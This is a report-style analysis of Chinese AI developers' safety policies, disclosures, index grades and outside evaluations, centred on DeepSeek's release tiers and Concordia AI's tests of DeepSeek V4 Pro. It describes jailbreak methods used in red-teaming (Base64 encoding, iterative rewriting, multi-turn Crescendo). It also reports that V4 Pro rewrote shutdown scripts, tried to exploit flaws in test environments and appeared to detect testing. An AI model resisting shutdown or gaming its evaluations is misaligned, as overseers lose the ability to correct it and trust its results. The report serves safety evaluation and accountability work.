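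Readers could learn a lot from a statement that gave, for example, the tier in each risk area, the models used for comparison and the scores without guardrails. But DeepSeek could probably satisfy the requirement with a paragraph saying that it tested the model in all four areas and found the risks acceptable.

### Should the threshold depend on competitors?

The tiers are relative to other companies' models, so a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. In the example, if another company published an open model that scored 70 for manipulation, Model X would drop from L3 to L1 in that area. If the new model were closed, Model X would drop to L2.

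The argument for this design is based on marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do. If a criminal can download an equally capable model today, withholding Model X protects almost no one and deprives researchers and small businesses of a useful tool. The L3 boundary follows from the same reasoning. As long as only closed models have an ability, their developers have some control over its use, and an open release would end that control.

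A relative threshold is also easier to apply. Nobody knows exactly what score on a hacking test corresponds to a serious attack on a hospital, but evaluators can tell fairly reliably whether one model scores higher than another. The comparison also stays up to date as models improve.

Small increases in capability are a problem because they add up. Suppose the best open model scores 55 for cyberattack capability, and five developers in turn publish models scoring 58, 61, 64, 67 and 70. Each can truthfully claim to have added only three points, but together they have added fifteen without anyone deciding whether the public should have a model that scores 70.

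DeepSeek seems to have considered that risk can build up over successive releases. Under its policy, evaluators record a model's marginal contribution to each risk and its cumulative contribution, which presumably covers this buildup. They also record how severe and likely the harm is and how uncertain they are. A DeepSeek model can't raise the open reference without a red-line analysis, since an L1 model is by definition weaker than the strongest open model. Developers usually want a new flagship to beat competing open models, so L2 may well be the normal tier for a DeepSeek flagship in at least one area.

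The more serious weakness is that other developers can raise the reference without following any policy, so the least cautious developer can in effect decide which models DeepSeek releases without special review. The weights of GLM-5.3, which Zhipu held back for two weeks, are now public. If DeepSeek judged hacking by ExploitBench alone, a new model scoring 50% would be L1 for cyberattacks compared with GLM-5.3 (54.4%), but at least L2 compared with GLM-5.2 (24.4%).

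The red lines are supposed to prevent this, because they stay fixed when a competitor releases a model. But DeepSeek requires red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. If the strongest open model has already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker one may have crossed it too and still be classed as L1. The general rule against releases with unacceptable risk might prevent its release, provided that the usual safety assessment is thorough enough. DeepSeek could simply require a red-line analysis of every model in any area where the open reference model is close to a red line.

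Marginal risk also depends on how many people can run a model. A smaller model with slightly lower scores might run on a single office computer, making the same dangerous skill available to many more people. It would be rated L1, but it could add more risk than a large L2 model. DeepSeek's evaluators could account for this when estimating marginal contribution, but the tier would not prompt them to.

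The relative threshold for the top level, L3, can make the policy stricter or looser. If American developers keep their strongest models off the market, and DeepSeek compares its models only with those that customers can use, DeepSeek's models will reach L3 sooner. When a stronger closed model goes on sale, DeepSeek could publish weights it had been holding back as L3, subject only to the L2 conditions.

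### Missing numbers and internal records

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, so even a model's tier is open to dispute. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, which tests finding vulnerabilities, but more than twenty points lower on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting them. A DeepSeek model with the same results would be L3 based on CyberGym and L2 based on ExploitBench. The published policy does not specify which test counts for more, or how close two scores must be to count as equal.

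There are good reasons not to make every threshold numerical. Developers can tune a model to score just under a limit, and a test that is hard today may be useless in a year. Western frameworks often lack numerical thresholds too. But when a company relies on judgement, readers need to see its reasoning, especially for L3 models.

Whether DeepSeek releases the weights of those models depends on the safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek requires documented evidence of a sufficient margin. The documents are internal, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they must be traceable written records. A regulator or court could therefore ask for them after an accident. Having to write the analysis down should also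 discourage the committee from approving a model without careful review.

DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis. The documentation for a release must give the main conclusions and the reasons for the decision, but these could be brief. Some of the analysis would have to stay secret, since a full account of how close a model came to helping with a nerve agent could help an attacker. DeepSeek could still publish which red line it considered, how it tested the model, how large it judged the margin to be and whether an outside expert agreed. Without these details, people may learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient but not how small a margin it would accept.

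## What have Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent published?

Of the three companies, Tencent has published the most about a current model. It filtered offensive hacking material out of the training data for Hy4, had two outside firms test the model, and released a system card (a document on a model's safety tests and known risks) with the weights on 20 November 2026. Moonshot published attack tests of Kimi K2 in 2025 and limited the hacking ability of its newest model in October 2026. Alibaba's main contribution is Qwen3Guard, a family of filters that anyone can download. Web and news searches turn up no safety framework from any of the three, and no rule on when they would withhold a model's weights.

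Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, the day DeepSeek published its risk policy, that Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent had all recently disclosed measures against misuse. Alibaba's filter is a tool that users can choose not to run, while Moonshot's tests show how one model responded to one set of attacks. Unlike a filter or a test result, DeepSeek's policy also restricts the company's future releases.

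### Alibaba's Qwen reports and the Qwen3Guard filters

Alibaba published safety results for its Qwen models fairly early. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) compares how often the largest Qwen2 model, OpenAI's GPT-4 and an open model from the French company Mistral gave harmful answers in several languages. Qwen2 did about as well as GPT-4. The prompts covered illegal activity, fraud, pornography and privacy, so the test dealt with everyday harms rather than weapons or large cyberattacks.

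The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) includes no comparable safety test, although Qwen3 was much more capable and could reason at length before answering. Alibaba reported its scores in mathematics, coding and many languages in detail. It may also have run safety tests and left the results out of the report.

A few months later Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of small language models trained to judge whether a prompt or an answer is safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, that cover 119 languages and dialects. One version judges a complete prompt or answer. The other checks an answer word by word as the main model writes it, so a company can cut off a dangerous answer before the user has seen all of it.

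Each verdict is safe, unsafe or controversial. Controversial means that reasonable people might disagree, and whoever runs the filter decides whether to block such cases. For example, a children's homework app could block them, while a newspaper archive could allow them.

The filter also names the kind of harm:

- violence
- non-violent illegal acts
- sexual content
- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
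- unethical acts, such as discrimination
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violation
- jailbreaks, for prompts only

These categories extend beyond content safety. Alibaba's definition of violence includes instructions for making, acquiring or using weapons, and its category of non-violent illegal acts includes hacking. But Qwen3Guard's labels are very broad. A gory short story and a method for producing nerve gas could both count as violence, and stealing a streaming password falls under the same category as attacking a power grid. A company that wanted to alert its security staff only to cases like the nerve gas method or the power grid attack would need another classifier.

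Alibaba trained the filters on about 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers. To find the controversial ones, its researchers trained a strict classifier and a lenient one by changing the balance of safe and unsafe examples, then ran both on data that neither had seen in training. They labelled an example controversial if the two classifiers disagreed, since it was probably near the boundary between safe and unsafe. This method can label a large dataset with little effort, but it misses borderline examples on which both classifiers make the same mistake.

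Alibaba reports that Qwen3Guard did better overall than earlier filters on public tests in English, Chinese and other languages. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A high F1 score is weak evidence that a filter catches rare dangers. Suppose a hypothetical test has 1,000 unsafe prompts, ten of them about growing pathogens. A filter catches the other 990, misses all ten about pathogens, and wrongly flags ten harmless prompts. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 99%, although it missed every prompt that matters most for catastrophic harm. To show that Qwen3Guard protects against severe misuse, Alibaba would need to report separate scores for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, on questions written by people who know those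 fields.

A second difficulty is that someone planning an attack can split the work into many innocent-looking requests, and a filter that judges one exchange at a time may pass all of them.

Releasing Qwen3Guard for free is still useful, because a small company that runs a downloaded model usually has no safety team and can put the filter in front of the model in an afternoon. The researchers also used Qwen3Guard to provide rewards while training a small Qwen model, which made the model itself safer. When they rewarded only safety, the model refused too much, so they added a reward for helpfulness.

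Qwen3Guard does not commit Alibaba to anything, however. The company could use it to score a new flagship, find that the model fails badly, and still publish the weights without breaking a promise. It is also unclear which Alibaba disclosure Reuters meant in December 2026. Searches turn up no framework from the company that year and no safety report for its recent flagships, though a safety section would be easy to miss among Alibaba's very large number of model pages.

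### Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2

Moonshot signed neither the Seoul nor the AIIA commitments, but it published more safety results for Kimi K2 than Alibaba did for Qwen3. Moonshot's results are in *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report that followed the model's release that July.

Moonshot used Promptfoo, an open-source program that writes attacks automatically. The program combines a forbidden topic with a method of asking. The topics included chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, malicious code and indiscriminate weapons, alongside more ordinary ones such as insults, privacy and copyright. The methods ranged from asking directly to these:

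- hiding the request in Base64, a simple way of encoding text
- rewriting a failed jailbreak again and again until one works
- starting with harmless questions and escalating over several turns, a method called Crescendo

Moonshot ran the same attacks on two DeepSeek models and a Qwen3 model, and people reviewed the results. K2 resisted nearly all direct requests about harmful and criminal topics. Encoding requests in Base64 hardly helped the attacker. Crescendo worked far more often, which is worrying because it takes patience but no technical skill.

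These tests cover severe misuse in the sense that their topics included weapons and cybercrime. Like DeepSeek's tests of R1, they don't measure how much a harmful answer from the model would help an attacker. They also used few prompts for each combination of topic and method, so the results for a single topic such as biological weapons are rough.

The report doesn't include tests for loss of control, such as whether K2 would resist being shut down. This gap is notable because Moonshot promoted K2 mainly for its ability to carry out tasks by itself. Moonshot also didn't set a pass mark for K2. The model's licence has a special condition about publicity, which requires very large commercial users to display the name Kimi K2.

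### Kimi K3 and the October restriction

Searches found no system card or safety framework that Moonshot published with Kimi K3. As with Alibaba, a technical report could still include a section on safety.

A competitor has shown that such tests are practical to run on open models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and rates the Beam model's effect as limited in all four areas. For biology, Beam's developers compared the model with twelve open models, including Kimi K3, Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. They tested knowledge, refusals and the ability to evade screening. Moonshot and Alibaba could have run similar tests on their own models before releasing them.

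Moonshot then limited the offensive cyber capabilities of its newest model in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026) identifies the model as Kimi K3.1 Pro. That article is an AI-written Swedish summary of a South China Morning Post report, so the name is less well sourced than the restriction.

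How well the restriction works after someone downloads the model depends on whether Moonshot filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse or only added a filter on its own servers. In each case, Moonshot has shown that it will give up some capability for safety, which a test result alone would not show. As far as searches reveal, it has not said publicly what level of hacking ability would make it do so again.

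### What Tencent removed from Hy4

Tencent launched Hy4 on its own services and through other providers on 4 November 2026. According to Reuters, it had filtered out training content on three subjects:

- exploit development
- reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program works without its source code
- penetration testing

Tencent removed lessons on exploits from Hy4's cybersecurity data but kept material on defence. Its launch announcement named biological safety as a priority, and Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, reports that the limits on cybersecurity data were meant to reduce the risk of harmful biological research as well as cyberattacks. Removing lessons on exploits seems unlikely to do much to reduce biological risk. Tencent may have taken separate measures for that, but the coverage describes the cyber filter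 much more precisely.

This safeguard suits an open model better than Qwen3Guard does, because someone who downloads Hy4 can't switch it off. It should also resist fine-tuning better than trained refusals do.

Hacking may be a harder case than biology, though. A model can be a good general assistant without knowing the details of a dangerous virus, but to be a good programmer it has to understand memory, networks and how code goes wrong, which is most of what a hacker needs. Tencent wanted Hy4 to be good at programming, and a model can learn the rest in post-training, as GLM-5.3 did.

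Tencent has also made further training easier. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that Tencent released the weights with fine-tuning resources under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use. *腾讯混元Hy4正式开源，覆盖四大开源社区* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports that the release includes the base model. Base models usually have no trained refusals, so the main protection for that version is probably whatever Tencent left out of the training data.

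Hy4's size also offers some protection. Its language part has 770 billion parameters, and at one byte each in the compressed format that Tencent supplies, the weights alone take up about 770 gigabytes. A lone criminal with a gaming computer can't retrain a model that large, but a well-funded group could rent the machines.

The filter also hinders defenders, such as the penetration testers companies hire to find holes before criminals do and the analysts who reverse-engineer malware to stop it. Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was better for defenders, but that restriction ended with the release, while Tencent's lasts until someone retrains its model.

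According to a headline in The Decoder, one of the sources Techkoll lists, Tencent's AI chief expects AI bioweapons but opposes closing off models in response. If the company shares that view, it needs safeguards that still work after its models are released, and data filtering is a reasonable place to start.

### The Hy4 system card and the outside tests

When it launched Hy4, Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights and system cards "in the coming days". It released both on 20 November, sixteen days later. 凤凰网 reports that the card covers how Tencent tested Hy4's safety, the results and the known risks. People who downloaded Hy4 could therefore read about its risks on the first day, while users of the hosted version had already been using it for two weeks without the card.

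Tencent described the card as continuing its practice of disclosing safety evaluations with its models, but the practice looks rather new. Tencent had released Hy4 preview with its weights on 28 August, and that release's model card, *Hy4 Preview*, lists benchmarks and known limitations in its table of contents but no safety section. Tencent could have published a safety evaluation elsewhere.

Comparing Hy4 with the preview, which has the same number of parameters, could also show whether the filter works. If Tencent trained the preview before it began filtering, an effective filter should make Hy4 score lower than the preview on a test such as ExploitBench, or at least make Hy4 improve much less at hacking than at other kinds of programming. The filter would have achieved little if Hy4 turned out to be better at hacking. Even if the preview is better, attackers can use it instead, because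 its weights are also public.

Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test Hy4 before release, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. Stan dates the testing to November but doesn't specify whether "release" means the hosted launch on the 4th or the release of the weights on the 20th. The distinction matters because Hy4 is an open model, and testers who had only the hosted service could not see how it behaves without Tencent's server-side filters.

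Stan gives no findings from either firm, and searches turn up no report by them. DeepSeek's arrangement that month was more transparent. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the testers state that they designed and ran the tests themselves, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that their pay did not depend on the outcome. They also published the report. Tencent deserves credit for seeking outside review before release, but readers can't tell how thorough the review was or whether Tencent changed anything as a result.

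Tencent's announcement gives less attention to loss of control than to cyberattacks and biology, even though the company advertises Hy4 as a step towards AI that improves itself. 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！* (2026), a launch report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes how Hy4 worked with Tencent's research agent, Hyra 2.0, to improve the software used to train a smaller model with the same design, which made training 20.1% faster. This is useful engineering and far from a loss of control. But Tencent presents the ability mainly as a selling point, while DeepSeek's policy treats models that improve themselves or build other AI systems as part of its loss-of-control risk.

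Tencent has not published any condition that Hy4 had to meet before the company released its weights. In a statement quoted by Reuters, it promised "a more responsible approach to model training, open-sourcing, and release". Tencent announced when it launched the model that it would release the weights, so cancelling after a bad result in a late test would have been embarrassing, though it might still have done so.

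### ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun

Searches found no safety framework, severe-risk test results or conditions on releasing weights from ByteDance, Baidu or StepFun, a Shanghai start-up. They may have tested their models privately. All three were among the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis review reported by China Economic Review. The AIIA commitments cover ByteDance and Baidu, but StepFun is not among the known signatories of either text. The lack of published safety information probably matters most for Baidu's open flagship models, because Baidu can't recall them.

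### How the six companies compare

In the table, "none found" means searches found nothing public, and "unconfirmed" means the Hy4 system card may cover the subject. The column on outside testing includes only tests the company arranged. Qwen3Guard does not count as a test of Alibaba's own models.

| Company | Safety framework | Tests for severe misuse | Tests for loss of control | Results at launch | Outside testing | Condition on releasing weights |
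|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None found | None found | None found | None found for recent flagships | None found | None found |
| Moonshot | None found | Refusal tests for Kimi K2, including weapons and cybercrime | None found | Soon after launch, for Kimi K2 | None found | None found |
| Tencent | None found | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | With Hy4's weights, sixteen days after the hosted launch | Alice and Fangcun AI, for Hy4; no findings found | None found |
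| ByteDance | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Baidu | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| StepFun | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

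## How often do Chinese models come with published safety results?

Chinese models rarely come with published safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and could match a published safety result to only 31 (3.6%). Nine models (1.1%) had a result at or before launch. The share would probably be higher for flagship models alone, but the published figures don't show by how much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades whole companies, gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D- and DeepSeek an F in July 2026. Both measures depend mostly on what companies make public, so they can miss unpublished tests.

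### What SemiAnalysis counted

The nine developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun, according to China Economic Review. SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a report on a Russian computer security site, has the fullest account of the method. SemiAnalysis counted only specific published results for a particular version of a model. The results could concern harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A company's general statement that it red-teams its models would presumably not qualify.

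The table divides up the 857 models. The rows with six and thirteen models come from subtraction.

| Published safety information | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Matched result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Matched result, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| Some disclosure, but no matched result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

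The simplest reading is that the sixteen late results are part of the 31, although SecurityLab describes them as "another" sixteen. If they were separate, 31, 16 and 813 would add up to 860, three more than the total.

Neither account explains the thirteen models in the fourth row. SemiAnalysis must have found something about their safety, or they would be among the 813. It may have found a score reported for a whole model family without specifying the version, or a model card that describes safety training without giving results. Counting all thirteen as having results would raise the share only from 3.6% to 5.1%.

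When developers published safety results after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. DeepSeek published its safety evaluation of R1 about eight months after releasing the model. Such delays matter most for open models, because developers can't recall them after release.

Even the nine prompt disclosures were often narrow. Only four, fewer than one in 200 of the models reviewed, covered behavioural safety, meaning how the model responds to requests it should handle carefully. Just three documents included tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm, and GLM-5.3's came closest to a proper assessment of this kind.

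### How small variants lower the share

Descriptions of SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases don't define a release. The total averages about 95 per company, or one every three weeks since the start of 2021, and several companies that didn't exist in 2021 had a faster pace. No developer produces a new flagship model that often, so SemiAnalysis must have included many smaller or specialised versions.

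Suppose a developer publishes a model in four sizes, each as a base model and as a chat model. It tests the largest chat model thoroughly and publishes the results on launch day. The developer's disclosure rate is 12.5% if each of the eight versions counts as a release, but 100% if the whole family counts as one.

Many flagships probably had no matched result either, so variants are unlikely to explain all of the low figure. If all 31 results belonged to flagships and every flagship had one, the nine companies would have released only 31 flagships in almost six years, or three to four each. That seems too few when DeepSeek alone released V3, R1 and V4 in that time. Calculating the share of flagships with a matched result would require knowing how many of the 857 models were flagships and how many of the 31 results belonged to them, and the published totals include neither number.

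A more useful count would leave out very small models and compressed copies but include any version that had substantial further training. A tiny model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe doesn't need a bioweapons test. But further training alone can make a model more dangerous, as GLM-5.3 showed, so leaving out every variant would also be a mistake.

Reasoning models are a good example of versions that deserve their own tests. SecurityLab calls them the most noticeable gap because 93% have no published safety results, though the share for all models is slightly higher, at 94.9%. The gap is still worrying because reasoning models are improving fastest, but SemiAnalysis's figures are not evidence that developers are more secretive about them.

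### No breakdown by company or year, and no American count

The published figures combine all nine companies and all years, so they can't show whether start-ups disclosed more than large firms. Individual cases don't answer this either. Moonshot, a start-up, published attack tests of Kimi K2, but Alibaba, a large firm, had published safety results for Qwen2 a year earlier.

Percentages for each company would also need careful reading, because they depend on how many versions the company releases. If a large firm published results for six of its 200 versions and a start-up for two of its 20, the large firm's share would be 3% and the start-up's 10%, even though the large firm had published results for three times as many versions.

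The total since 2021 is equally unhelpful for judging recent progress. If the nine companies published results for every one of their next 50 releases, the share would still be only 8.9% (81 of 907), and a reader could easily mistake this complete change of practice for a small improvement. The count also ended before Tencent's Hy4 system card and DeepSeek's risk policy came out. A yearly count would show whether such steps are becoming normal.

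There seems to be no equivalent count for American developers. Google and Meta also publish many small models, and their shares might be low if someone counted every version. The 3.6% figure therefore shows that Chinese developers publish safety results for few of their models, but not that they do so less often than American developers.

SemiAnalysis argues that Chinese safety policy currently restrains services already in operation more than the development and release of frontier models. The filing rules support this, since they focus on content. SecurityLab adds that the government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Those targets give the government a reason to avoid slowing releases, although it could require companies to publish test results without causing long delays.

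### Grades for Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek

The Future of Life Institute compares Chinese and Western companies by the same criteria. The July 2026 edition of its comparison covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. Seven outside reviewers graded them on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence available up to 3 June. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their scores.

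The table includes Anthropic, which came first, and xAI, the lowest-ranked American company.

| Domain (number of indicators) | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | F | F | F | D- | C+ |
| Current harms (9) | C- | C- | D- | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks (4) | D- | D- | F | D | B- |
| Existential safety (4) | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability (4) | F | D- | F | F | B |
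| Information sharing (10) | D | D | D- | D | B+ |
| **Overall** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **F (0.47)** | **F (0.65)** | **C+ (2.66)** |

Zhipu and Alibaba are effectively tied. Zhipu ranks higher by 0.01, but Alibaba has an equal or better grade in every domain.

The Chinese companies do best on current harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba score higher than Meta (D-) and xAI. Four of the nine indicators in this domain are safety benchmarks, which measure how models behave. The others include watermarking, privacy, military use and protection against harmful fine-tuning, so the grade reflects more than model behaviour. All three Chinese companies fail risk assessment. That domain covers dangerous-capability tests, how hard companies try to draw out a model's full abilities, independent review, outside testing before launch and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. It also covers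 human uplift trials, which measure whether people get further with a harmful task when they have a model's help.

The institute praised some aspects of Zhipu's and Alibaba's work but gave DeepSeek no such praise. It called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and noted its arrangements for responding to incidents. It credited Alibaba with unexpectedly strong benchmark results and with disclosing more than its peers about misalignment propensity, roughly a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Alibaba may therefore have published relevant tests that a search for safety reports would miss.

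Grades have both risen and fallen since 2025. The July 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute thought that recent steps by some lower-ranked companies could help close the gap with the leaders by the next edition. Zhipu and DeepSeek then fell back, but from July 2025 to July 2026 both gained slightly on Anthropic, whose score barely changed. Zhipu's gap with Anthropic narrowed from 2.02 points to 1.78 over that year.

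Small movements like these may reflect changes in the index as well as in the companies. The July 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the previous one and added two, on military use and on how companies handle serious incidents. A company could do worse because of a new indicator without changing its behaviour.

The grades also predate DeepSeek's risk policy and Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3. DeepSeek failed the frameworks domain partly because it had published no framework, so that grade should improve in the next edition.

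### Does the index favour Western forms of disclosure?

A Chinese company could object that the institute gives credit for the kinds of documents that Western companies are used to producing. The list of indicators lends this some support. Half of the ten information-sharing indicators concern voluntary commitments:

- the Seoul commitments
- the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI
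- reporting under the G7's Hiroshima process
- endorsement of an October 2025 statement on superintelligence
- participation in the institute's own survey

No indicator covers the AIIA commitments or filing with the Chinese internet regulator. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, as do 16 of the survey's 34 questions.

*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not respond to the survey. These four companies took the bottom four places. A company that doesn't respond loses credit for participation and leaves reviewers with less evidence on everything else. The ranking doesn't prove that not responding caused the low grades, because companies with more safety work to describe may be more willing to answer.

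The Future of Life Institute says poor safety is not a regional problem, noting that the three failing companies are xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. It also says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment", which suggests that the reviewers took Chinese rules into account. One of the seven reviewers, Zeng Yi, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

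Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, was more cautious in an interview for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). He called it an open question whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have been at it the longest, and declined to speculate.

These replies address the charge of national bias better than the objection about documents, because xAI could fail for its own reasons even if the index undervalued the reports DeepSeek sends to its regulator.

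But the objection can't explain the failing grades for risk assessment. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen is useful in any country, and CAICT itself has pointed Chinese companies to Western groups' work on such tests. Zhipu also answered the survey, which includes questions about outside testing before deployment, and still received an F. The indicator for human uplift trials probably did little to put Zhipu behind the leaders, since Krishan reports that the panel found no such trials at any of the nine companies.

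The deeper disagreement is over whether following the government's rules is enough. The institute recommended that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek each publish a framework and governance structure, set up a whistleblower policy, and do proactive safety research instead of leaving safety to regulation. The reviewers called complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity". They have the stronger case for now, because China's binding rules barely cover dangerous capabilities. If the law did set limits on those capabilities, a company could reasonably reply that obeying a regulator is more accountable than writing its own promises.

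### What companies may have tested privately

Developers must have tested some of the 813 models for the filing assessment, whose results go to the regulator and not to the public, and SemiAnalysis did not conclude that the models were untested. Companies may also run other tests without publishing the results, and can still use them to stop a bad release.

A lack of published content safety results is weak evidence that a company didn't test. It is somewhat stronger evidence for severe risks, because the filing rules don't require tests for them and a company that did well would have a commercial reason to advertise it. A company may still have tested for severe risks without publishing, since a detailed biology test could help an attacker and a bad result could attract attention from regulators at home and abroad.

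The fact that a developer published safety results doesn't show how thorough its testing was. The SemiAnalysis count could presumably give a few dozen jailbreak attempts the same credit as months of expert testing. Stanford CRFM looks more closely at what a disclosure contains. It accepts that DeepSeek explained how it acquired V3's training data, but notes that the explanation doesn't distinguish pages DeepSeek crawled from datasets that already existed. A similar review of safety results could show whether the testing was quick or thorough. Where the weights are public, outside researchers can also run the tests themselves.

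## How well do the safeguards hold up in outside tests?

The safeguards of the best Chinese models now stop many openly malicious requests but often fail against attackers who adapt to the model's refusals. The most detailed evidence is Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, published on 25 November 2026. Under attack, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points. US government tests found weak safeguards in several other Chinese models. V4 Pro also rewrote scripts meant to shut it down, but this result is hard to interpret because the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

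### What Concordia AI tested

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August 2026 as an update to the April version, V4 Pro 0424. Concordia ran 36 evaluations on the update, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured what the model can do, thirteen how it tends to behave, and seven how well it resists attacks. They covered five risk areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For comparison, Concordia also tested the April version, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

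The testers had black-box access, so they sent the model prompts and tasks and judged its responses without examining its weights. Black-box tests show what a user can get out of a model by prompting it, but not what someone could get by downloading the weights and training the refusals away, which would probably be more.

Concordia ran V4 Pro with additional guardrails, which resembles a hosted service, and without them, which resembles a downloaded copy. DeepSeek's policy now also requires its own evaluators to consider downloaded copies.

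Concordia AI also checked for errors that could distort the scores. A model looks less capable than it is if it refuses a hacking task, and more capable if it saw the questions in training or reaches the right answer by cheating. The testers noticed that V4 Pro sometimes tried to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment, though it rarely found a shortcut.

| Risk area | What V4 Pro 0813 could do | Where it fell short |
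|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Help users find and exploit vulnerabilities | Could not complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beat human baselines on some tests, and help with laboratory troubleshooting and reading DNA and protein sequences | Not shown to help with every stage of making a weapon |
| Chemistry | Show substantial knowledge | Behind the best models tested in advanced reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds |
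| Harmful manipulation | Argue for harmful positions more readily than the rival models | Covert attempts were easier to spot than the April version's |
| Loss of control | Rewrite shutdown scripts in some tests | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long |

Concordia rated the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open model and the best closed model in all five areas. Concordia was most concerned about cyberattacks and biology.

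### How far the scores fell under attack

Suppose a model scores 90 for safety in one risk area when nobody is trying to get around its safeguards. An attack that lowered the score by 50 points would leave it at 40, and guardrails that recovered 30 points would bring it back to 70. These numbers are invented, but the fall and recovery are within the ranges Concordia found.

Readers can't subtract one range from the other, because the area with the largest fall may not be the one with the smallest recovery. If it were, V4 Pro would still be about 47 points down there with its guardrails on. Guardrails helped most in biology, possibly because a filter can recognise a question about pathogens more easily than a hacking request, which may look like ordinary programming.

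With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models and much safer than the April version. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research group FAR.AI, had found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across several high-risk areas that spring.

The August version broke safety rules much more often without guardrails. This difference matters more because the guarded service may not have lasted long. DeepSeek planned to send all V4 Pro requests to a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, from 14 September, according to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). If it did, the guarded version had left DeepSeek's own service ten weeks before Concordia published, while people who had downloaded the weights could keep using the unguarded one.

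### Why a weaker model can be easier to misuse

Concordia found that V4 Pro had less dangerous capabilities than its rivals but also weak safeguards. A developer can be behind on both, because capability is what a model can do, while safeguards affect whether it complies when a malicious user asks.

A less capable hosted model can give an attacker more help if its safeguards are weaker. For example, a hypothetical model might be able to complete 80 of 100 harmful tasks but have safeguards that let through only 5% of attempts, so an attacker who tries each task once would get about four done. With a second model that can complete only 40 of the tasks but whose safeguards let through 70% of attempts, the attacker would get about 28 done, seven times as many.

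Kimi K3 is a real example of the same combination. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, examined it together in July 2026 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it did not run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 on average. The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models finished in six and seven.

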